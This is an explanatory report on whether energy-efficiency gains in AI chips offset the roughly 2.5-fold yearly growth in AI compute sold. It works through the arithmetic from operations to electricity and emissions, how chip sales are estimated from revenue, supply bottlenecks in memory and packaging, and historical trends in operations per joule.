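# Growth in demand for machine learning hardware and whether efficiency gains offset it

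## What has to be compared

Machine learning hardware consists of the specialised chips on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence (AI), the servers that hold the chips and the data centres that house the servers. Running it uses electricity, and making it takes energy and metals. Companies buy more of it every year, but each new generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity. Demand for power therefore grows more slowly than computing does, and could in principle shrink. According to *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. Some definitions and arithmetic are needed to convert these two rates into electricity use and then emissions.

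### Chips and operations

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of machine learning. A machine learning model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers. Each calculation is simple, but there are enormous numbers of them, which suits a chip that does many at once (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*). The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use them for training, which makes a model by adjusting its numbers to fit data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

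The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip can do in a second. "Compute" can mean either the number of operations or the capacity to do them. Training a recent leading language model takes about 10²⁶ operations, and one chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

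Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Both speeds have to be for the same number format, because halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed.

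Hardware energy efficiency is the number of operations per second that a chip delivers for each watt. Since a watt is one joule per second, this equals operations per joule. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses the common method of dividing a chip's peak speed by its thermal design power (TDP). TDP is the heat that the cooling must be able to remove, and it is effectively the most power the chip can draw continuously, because nearly all of its electricity becomes heat. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers.

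### From operations to electricity

Two lines of accounting connect the computing that people want with the burden it causes:

electricity = operations performed ÷ realised operations per joule × overhead

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity + embodied emissions

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) multiplies nearly the same factors to estimate emissions from running hardware during training. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "realised", as an imaginary chip with round numbers shows.

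A hypothetical chip with a TDP of 1,000 watts and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second has a nominal efficiency of 10¹² operations per joule. In practice, it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Engineers measure how much of the peak speed is used with model FLOPs utilisation, which is the operations per second that the model's own arithmetic requires divided by the chip's peak. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

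Its power draw is also below the rating, though by less. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements of an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data. Even heavy training drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts, and power estimates based on the rating were off by 27–37%. If the imaginary chip draws 800 watts, it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 800, or 5 × 10¹¹, operations per joule, which is half its rated efficiency.

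Realised efficiency equals paper efficiency times the share of peak speed, divided by the share of rated power (here 0.4 ÷ 0.8). A new chip with twice the paper efficiency of an old one saves no energy if it reaches only half the old chip's share of peak speed while drawing the same share of rated power. Idle time also lowers realised efficiency, because an idle server still draws power. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them that the true share could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly.

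Over a year of continuous work, the imaginary chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations and uses 7,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The rest of the data centre uses about as much again, which brings the total to 14,000 kWh. Epoch AI breaks this overhead into three factors for a data centre at full load: 1.53 for the other parts of the server, 1.14 for networking and other computing equipment outside it, and 1.4 for cooling and power losses. These multiply to 2.44. The 1.4 is a peak version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Averages over a year can be much lower. Smith and colleagues put the PUE of American facilities for AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, which lowers the product of the three factors to 2.0, the overhead used here.

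PUE alone doesn't show how much of a data center's electricity reaches the accelerators. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) gives Google's PUE as 1.09, which means that almost all the electricity went to computing equipment. That category includes processors, memory and even the fans inside a server, so a building can have an excellent PUE while its accelerators use little more than half the power.

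The round numbers are reasonably close to measured values. The imaginary chip uses 1.1 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations, including overhead. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, measured between 0.86 and 2.53 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations for five TPU models used in Google's data centres.

### From electricity to emissions

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the imaginary chip's 14,000 kWh cause 5,600 kg of emissions a year. This is its operational impact, which comes from running the chip. Its embodied impact comes from making it, from mining to the finished product.

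The standard way to work out an embodied impact is a life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's burdens over defined stages of its life. The result depends on which stages are included. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, stop at the factory gate and count the depletion of metals as well as carbon. Schneider and colleagues continue through disposal and include a share of the host server and of the data centre's construction. Their estimate is 1,101 kg for a TPU v5p, a chip with a measured draw of 331 watts. Scaling that figure by power gives about 2,500 kg for the imaginary chip. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to spread the embodied emissions over the hardware's working life. Over five years, this adds 500 kg a year and brings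 the yearly total to 6,100 kg.

Manufacturing is 8% of that total. With much cleaner electricity, at 40 grams per kWh, operational emissions for the same chip would fall to 560 kg and manufacturing would make up nearly half of the total. For Google's TPUs, Schneider and colleagues put the embodied share at about 10% when they used the average carbon intensity of the local grids, and at about 30% after crediting Google's purchases of clean energy. A gain in operations per joule reduces manufacturing emissions only if it also lets a company buy fewer chips.

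### How growth rates combine

Suppose the owner replaces the imaginary chip with hardware that is twice as efficient. The same work now takes 7,000 kWh a year. Twice the work takes 14,000 kWh, the same as the original chip used, and three times the work takes 21,000 kWh. If utilisation and overhead stay the same, the growth factor for power is the growth factor for compute divided by the growth factor for efficiency. If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8-fold. This is an increase of about 79%. Subtracting the percentages (150% minus 40%) would wrongly give 110%.

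Many sources give doubling times instead of yearly factors. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor:

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | about 2 years |
| 1.8-fold | about 14 months |
| 2.5-fold | about 9 months |

The number of times power doubles per year is the number of times compute doubles minus the number of times efficiency doubles. Doubling times can't be subtracted this way. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles about 1.3 times a year, and efficiency doubles about 0.5 times, so power doubles about 0.8 times.

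The conversion is also a useful check on published figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives efficiency growth as roughly 40% a year, with a doubling about every 2.7 years, but doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of the same trend pairs 40% with a doubling every two years, which is consistent. Over five years, efficiency would increase 5.4-fold at 40% a year and 3.6-fold at 29%.

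### Yearly sales and the installed stock

Electricity use depends on every chip in operation, including those sold in earlier years. Growth in annual sales is easy to confuse with growth in this total. For example, an industry might start from nothing and double both the compute it sells and the efficiency of its new chips every year, with each chip lasting five years.

| Year | Compute sold (year 1 = 1) | Operations per joule (year 1 = 1) | Power added (MW) | Power retired (MW) | Total power (MW) |
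|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 7 | 64 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

Even though efficiency keeps pace exactly with sales from the start, total power rises fivefold before it levels off. The installed chips are also less efficient on average than the newest ones. In year 5 they provide 31 units of compute on 500 megawatts, only about 40% as much per joule as the chips sold that year.

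Retirements matter much less when sales grow faster than efficiency. If the power of each year's new chips grows 1.8-fold a year, the five-year-old chips being retired remove only about 5% as much power as the new ones add. Epoch AI can therefore leave retirements out of its running totals without much error. In the model of Smith and colleagues, cutting the assumed lifetime from five years to four still lowers the forecast for American data centres' electricity use in 2030 by 9%.

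The megawatts in the table are power capacity, meaning what the equipment could draw at full load. Electricity consumption is what it uses over a year. One gigawatt of capacity uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at full load and half that at half load. Epoch AI estimates capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their thermal design power (TDP) and by an overhead factor of 2.5, and warns that the result is not consumption. Consumption can rise without any added capacity. When Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle, their projected electricity use for 2030 rises by about a fifth.

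### What "offset" can mean

Whether efficiency offset demand depends on what is compared. When the owner of the imaginary chip doubled its efficiency and tripled its work, electricity use rose from 14,000 to 21,000 kWh a year. Efficiency offset demand if the measure is energy per operation, which halved, but not if it is total electricity, which rose by half. The new total is also half the 42,000 kWh that the tripled workload would have used on the old hardware, but that comparison only holds if the owner would have tripled the work even without the efficiency gain.

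Google's publications contain real cases of all three. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the energy for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. But 33 times as many such prompts would use as much energy as before, and the median gives little information about the heaviest uses. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, reports that the company's total electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that the data centres are getting more efficient, but the AI infrastructure is growing faster.

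Yet Brandt also writes that Google's carbon footprint would have been five times larger without its efficiency measures and clean energy purchases. This comparison with a hypothetical footprint cannot isolate the effect of efficiency, because it includes the clean energy purchases. Any such comparison depends on how much computing would have happened without the efficiency gains, which may increase use by making computing cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the extra use consumes more than the gains save, they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox. If use does increase, a comparison that holds the amount of computing fixed overstates the saving, because it counts electricity that nobody would have used without the gains.

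Studies that answer different versions of the question can therefore seem to disagree when they do not. Smith and colleagues conclude that growing demand for computing more than offset the effect of hardware efficiency gains on the total electricity use of American data centres. A 33-fold fall in the energy used per prompt is not evidence against that conclusion. Claims about totals also need to specify which total, because different totals can move in opposite directions. In the year when Google's electricity demand rose 37%, its supply-chain emissions rose 25%, while its operational emissions, after credit for clean energy purchases, fell 2%.

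## How many AI chips are made and bought

The 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of new chips is an estimate, because the companies that design AI chips rarely publish how many they sell. Nvidia has given totals for two generations of its chips and Amazon has given some volumes, but Google releases no numbers for its TPUs. Outsiders mostly infer the number of chips from how much money is spent on them.

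### Estimating sales from revenue

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales database explains how the group estimates sales for six chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia reports its data centre computing revenue every quarter. The researchers split this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present results, then divide each part by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold.

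The price per chip is the weakest part of this estimate. The researchers attribute about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Published prices for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the chip and others include a share of the server.

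The estimates for Nvidia, at least, can be checked against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China, for $100 billion. He also gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, the next generation, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so this means 3 million chips. The revenue model's estimates were 4.3 million for Hopper, which is 8% too high, and 2.5 million for Blackwell, which is 15% too low. These errors are small for such an indirect method.

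Google's chip purchases take more steps to estimate. Broadcom, a chip company, turns Google's designs into finished TPUs and sells them to Google. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue of $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives have said that 65–70% of its AI chip revenue comes from custom accelerators, which would be $8–8.5 billion that year. Meta accounted for about $1 billion of that, leaving $7–7.5 billion for TPUs. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so the researchers estimate the price of each model by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and assuming that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit. This gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7. Other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and at $8,000 the same revenue would mean 50% more chips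 than at $12,000.

There is even less evidence on Huawei. Estimates of its 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You et al. chose a figure close to the higher estimate because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail, and because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made with an entirely Chinese supply chain.

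Epoch AI describes most of the 90% intervals in the database as extending roughly 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate. At least one interval was too narrow. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million, based on the size of two data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026 it switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed and cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. In January 2026 it had raised its estimate of Google's compute by 36% but its count of Google's chips by only 5%, because experts said that Google moves to new TPU models faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

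The database leaves out custom chips from Meta and Microsoft, accelerators from Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, and gaming cards that some people use for AI. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chip families make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it bases this partly on the idea that any maker as large as AMD would have attracted attention. The running totals still include retired chips. They can also include chips that aren't in use yet, because the researchers try to count chips when customers receive them, and installation can take longer.

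### Chips, compute, power and money

Chip sales can be measured by number of chips, computing power, rated power draw or price, and these four measures can move in different directions. The table shows totals across all Nvidia models in Epoch AI's January 2026 data for three quarters. Rated power covers only the chips, not servers or cooling.

| Quarter | Chips | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Rated power (MW) | Spending |
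|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | 91 | $2.7 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | 80 | $2.7 billion |
| Q3 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 664 | $23.1 billion |

Between the first two rows, Nvidia's customers spent the same amount but got a third fewer chips, because they were switching from the A100 to the H100, which costs about twice as much and is about three times as fast on 8-bit numbers. Together, the chips they bought had 28% more computing power and a 12% lower power rating. In the boom that followed, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024, the number of chips sold per quarter rose 4.7-fold, their total rated power 7.3-fold and their total computing power 11.7-fold. Counting only chips would miss more than half of the growth in computing power and about a third of the growth in rated power.

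Nvidia's chip sales then hardly changed for a year, but the computing power sold more than doubled. In the same data, its sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 were about 1.2 million chips. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that customers spent $15.5 billion on the first version of Blackwell in Nvidia's rack systems and $32 billion on the second. Dividing these sums by the midpoints of You and colleagues' price ranges also gives about 1.2 million chips. More than a quarter of the chips sold in late 2024 were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules and which count as only 0.15 of an H100 each. Nearly all those sold a year later were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100s each.

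Google's growth in 2026 came from both more chips and more powerful ones. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, as the average per TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5.

Spending is the easiest of the four to compare with other sources. The estimates by chip type add up to about $51 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $60 billion for the fourth. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) puts the third quarter at $58 billion. It also counts AI processors that are not accelerators, so its total should be somewhat higher.

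Spending on AI chips grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala*, a page of that researcher's analyses, reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more compute each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, buyers can get 2.5 times as much compute as the year before by spending 1.7 times as much.

H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure, because they reflect only peak arithmetic speed. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. They keep long records of their work, so running them depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes these speeds and found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute, the standard measure, grew 2.6-fold.

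### Is growth slowing?

Two growth rates that Epoch AI published in 2026 look contradictory. In January, it estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold (*global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October, it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023.

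The choice of years explains most of the gap between the headlines, although one describes the total stock of chips and the other describes new chips. The January figure also came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, according to the method quoted in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. That trend began in 2022, so it included the rush for H100s that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of 6-fold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year. Both estimates can therefore be right about every year they cover, and the lower one is not evidence that growth slowed between January and October.

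The records start in 2022 for Nvidia and 2023 for Google, but only in 2024 for the other designers. In the January data, those designers supplied about 25% of all the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. A trend that starts before 2024 therefore looks too steep unless the analysts correct for the wider coverage.

Growth in the stock can also slow while sales keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that the compute installed that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is set at 100, these figures imply that companies added 74 in 2024 and 200 in 2025. The stock would then have been 26 at the start of 2024 and grown almost fourfold that year. If additions grow another 2.5-fold in 2026, to 500, the stock will grow only 2.7-fold, from 300 to 800. The stock grew faster in the earlier years because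 so few chips were already in place.

Growth clearly slowed from 2023 to 2024, but it had been unusually fast in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that installed Nvidia computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, even with the 2023 surge included. It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. In October, Epoch AI found some signs that it had, but they were not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

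Figures published since then give little support to a slowdown. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If each dollar also bought 49% more performance than a year earlier, Nvidia's customers received about 3.1 times as much compute. That is probably too high, because data centre revenue includes networking equipment and memory has become more expensive. With half that improvement per dollar, they would still have received 2.6 times as much.

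Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's securities filing. That would be 12% more than in the third quarter, but only about 4% more per week, because the fourth quarter has an extra week. The forecast assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China.

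### Who buys, and why

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI estimated from records of who acquired which chips. Companies like these, which operate very large data centres, are called hyperscalers. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

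Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, its largest customers, are now growing more slowly than its sales to other customers. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. Given the growth of the whole division, hyperscalers' purchases must have risen by roughly 70%. Their share of the world's compute may not be falling, though, because Google and Amazon are also buying large numbers of chips of their own design.

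Companies buy AI chips partly to train models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a similar rate, 4-fold to 5-fold a year, for notable models of all kinds since 2010. The supply of new chips grows more slowly, so developers can keep up this pace only if the largest training runs take a growing share of the world's chips, last longer or use the chips more efficiently.

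The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew even faster, about 4-fold a year, because the newer hardware was more efficient. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That spending is growing about 4-fold a year, against 3-fold at OpenAI. But much of the world's AI compute still belongs to neither company and serves other purposes, so their growth rates are a poor guide to the total.

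The other large reason is the use of finished models. More people use them, and agents can generate a great deal of text for a single request. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In an extreme case, researchers at OpenAI have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. That rate can't last long, and it describes a small group with unusual access, but it suggests how quickly agents can raise the amount of computing one person uses.

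The large buyers' capital spending includes these purchases, along with buildings, land and equipment unrelated to AI. Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Supply Side AI's *Week in Review*, an industry newsletter, gives a forecast of $725 billion for the four major cloud providers in 2026, including up to $190 billion from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

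Financing may become harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside to keep expanding. Some AI computing projects already use outside money. Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first $35 billion went to a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic.

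### What limits supply

Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Sales growth therefore reflects how fast manufacturers can expand production, and demand at current prices may be growing faster than sales.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for nearly all advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that supplies the logic dies with data. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory into a finished unit, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages limits production of the finished chips.

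Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024, and memory limited it through 2025. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and memory, not logic dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the memory shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. The shortage also raised prices for smartphones, cars and game consoles, which need memory from the same suppliers.

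In 2026, the supply of logic dies has also become a concern. The newsletter Supply Side AI now considers TSMC's most advanced production lines the binding limit. It expects a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to last through 2027. These machines print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

The suppliers' plans still point to rapid growth. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and the company raised its forecast for its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of 2027. It has also revised its pricing for that year in response to higher costs, so some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices rather than more chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue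 to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said this revenue could double next year.

In January 2026, TechInsights forecast much slower growth, with the market rising 35% a year in value and 18% in the number of chips, to more than $800 billion in 2030. If performance per chip keeps rising at its rate since 2015, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.6-fold a year, 18% more chips would mean roughly 1.9 times as much compute each year, a clear slowdown from 2.5-fold. But the forecast is already hard to reconcile with Nvidia's data centre revenue, which in 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier.

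Electricity supply also limits how many chips can be used. The arrangement between Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the rated power of all the chips it had counted by January 2026 at just over 10 gigawatts, or more than 20 with the servers and buildings around them. Two companies would thus need about as much new power capacity in three years as all the chips the industry had bought until then require. If grid connections or new power plants are delayed, the chips will appear in the sales figures well before they use any electricity.

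## How much computing a chip does per watt

When a site has a fixed supply of power, the number of operations a chip performs per joule determines how much computing the site's owner can install. The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved for years, but more slowly than that of computers in general did in the second half of the twentieth century, and far more slowly than demand for AI computing is growing now.

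### The long record

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford University, and three colleagues compiled data on computers built between 1946 and 2009. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011) reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years, or grown 56% a year. This pattern is now called Koomey's law. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, later found that growth had slowed after 2000 to a doubling roughly every 2.6 years, or about 30% a year. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies efficiency by about 80 and the newer one by about 14. Even the older rate would not offset today's growth in AI computing. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.56-fold, power use would still grow 1.6-fold a year.

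The fast early progress came from shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM calculated the effect of reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k. The energy of one switch is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge moved per volt. C falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k², so each switch takes 1/k³ as much energy. The smaller transistor also switches k times as fast, so its power falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, a chip of the same size does k³ times as much work with the same power. A new generation of manufacturing typically halved a transistor's area, which makes k about 1.4 and the gain in operations per joule about 2.8-fold.

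Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor dimensions. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises roughly tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which it turns on. At around one volt, further cuts would have added more leakage energy than they saved in switching energy. If voltage stays fixed, making a transistor's dimensions 1.4 times smaller reduces the energy per switch only 1.4-fold, instead of 2.8-fold. Twice as many transistors in the same area, each switching faster, would also overheat the chip. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and looked for other ways to do more computation per joule. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found no significant change in the clock speed of machine learning chips released since 2010.

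### How fast AI chips improve

That study also estimated energy efficiency from the 32-bit speed and TDP of 43 machine learning chips. It found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years (interval 2.7 to 3.3), or grew 26% a year. For general graphics processors, efficiency doubled every 2.7 years. That number may be the source of the mismatched doubling time in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips.

The 40% rate, which Epoch AI published in October 2024 and still gives on its energy page, covers only the leading GPUs and TPUs. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 29-fold at 40% a year, compared with 10-fold at 26%.

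Number format accounts for part of the disagreement. The 2023 study used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic because both old and new chips support it, but AI companies now use it little. The most efficient chip in the study's data was Nvidia's L40, a card that also handles graphics, at about 3 × 10¹¹ 32-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs only about a third as many per joule. But it runs 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as 32-bit, and 8-bit about 30 times as fast. AI developers buy it for those speeds, and a trend in 32-bit arithmetic leaves out nearly all of that gain.

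Average efficiency also depends on which chips are sold, because buyers don't buy only the most efficient one. Dividing the total computing power of the Nvidia chips sold in a quarter by their total rated power, both from Epoch AI's sales data, gives 780 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the second quarter of 2022 and 1,250 in the third quarter of 2024, a gain of about 23% a year. An H100 provides 1,430 per megawatt. The 2024 average was lower partly because it included slowed-down H20s.

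| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average Nvidia chip sold, 2022–2024, 8-bit | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 43 machine learning chips, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| OpenAI's data centres, 2024–2025 | about 33% | 2.4 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% | 2 years |

The OpenAI figure follows from Epoch AI's estimates of growth in the company's computing power and electrical capacity. The supercomputer figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which attributes almost all of the gain to more efficient chips.

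The lower figures are probably more accurate for the comparison with demand. The 2.5-fold growth in compute covers all chips sold and counts 8-bit operations, so it should be compared with the efficiency of the average chip sold, also measured in 8-bit operations. If efficiency grows 23% a year instead of 40%, the total rated power of each year's new chips doubles instead of growing 1.8-fold. Over five years, it grows 34-fold instead of 18-fold.

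### Where the gains came from

The peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about 1,000-fold in a decade, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. In a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions (chiefly those for multiplying matrices), 2.5 to finer manufacturing and 2 to skipping zeros.

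These figures measure speed, but rated power also rose, from 235 to 700 watts, so operations per joule improved about 340-fold, or nearly 80% a year. That is far above any rate in the table because Dally compared 32-bit operations on the old chip with 8-bit operations on the new one and counted operations skipped because of zeros as if they had been performed. Most of the increase came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times.

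Chips can do more computing per watt by using numbers with fewer bits. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuit about 16 times smaller and cuts its energy use by a similar factor. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that, with the manufacturing technology of a few years earlier, a 32-bit multiplication took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit integer multiplication took 0.2. AI models tolerate the loss of precision because their output depends on many numbers, and small rounding errors mostly cancel out.

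Nvidia's current chips can compute with numbers stored in as few as 4 bits, which can express only 16 different values. To keep the results accurate, Nvidia's 4-bit format stores an extra scaling factor for each block of 16 numbers. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then 1, and with so few values it becomes much harder to preserve a model's accuracy. Some of the savings already available have not reached users. Epoch AI found that previous new formats took three to four years to spread, and training often needs more bits than inference.

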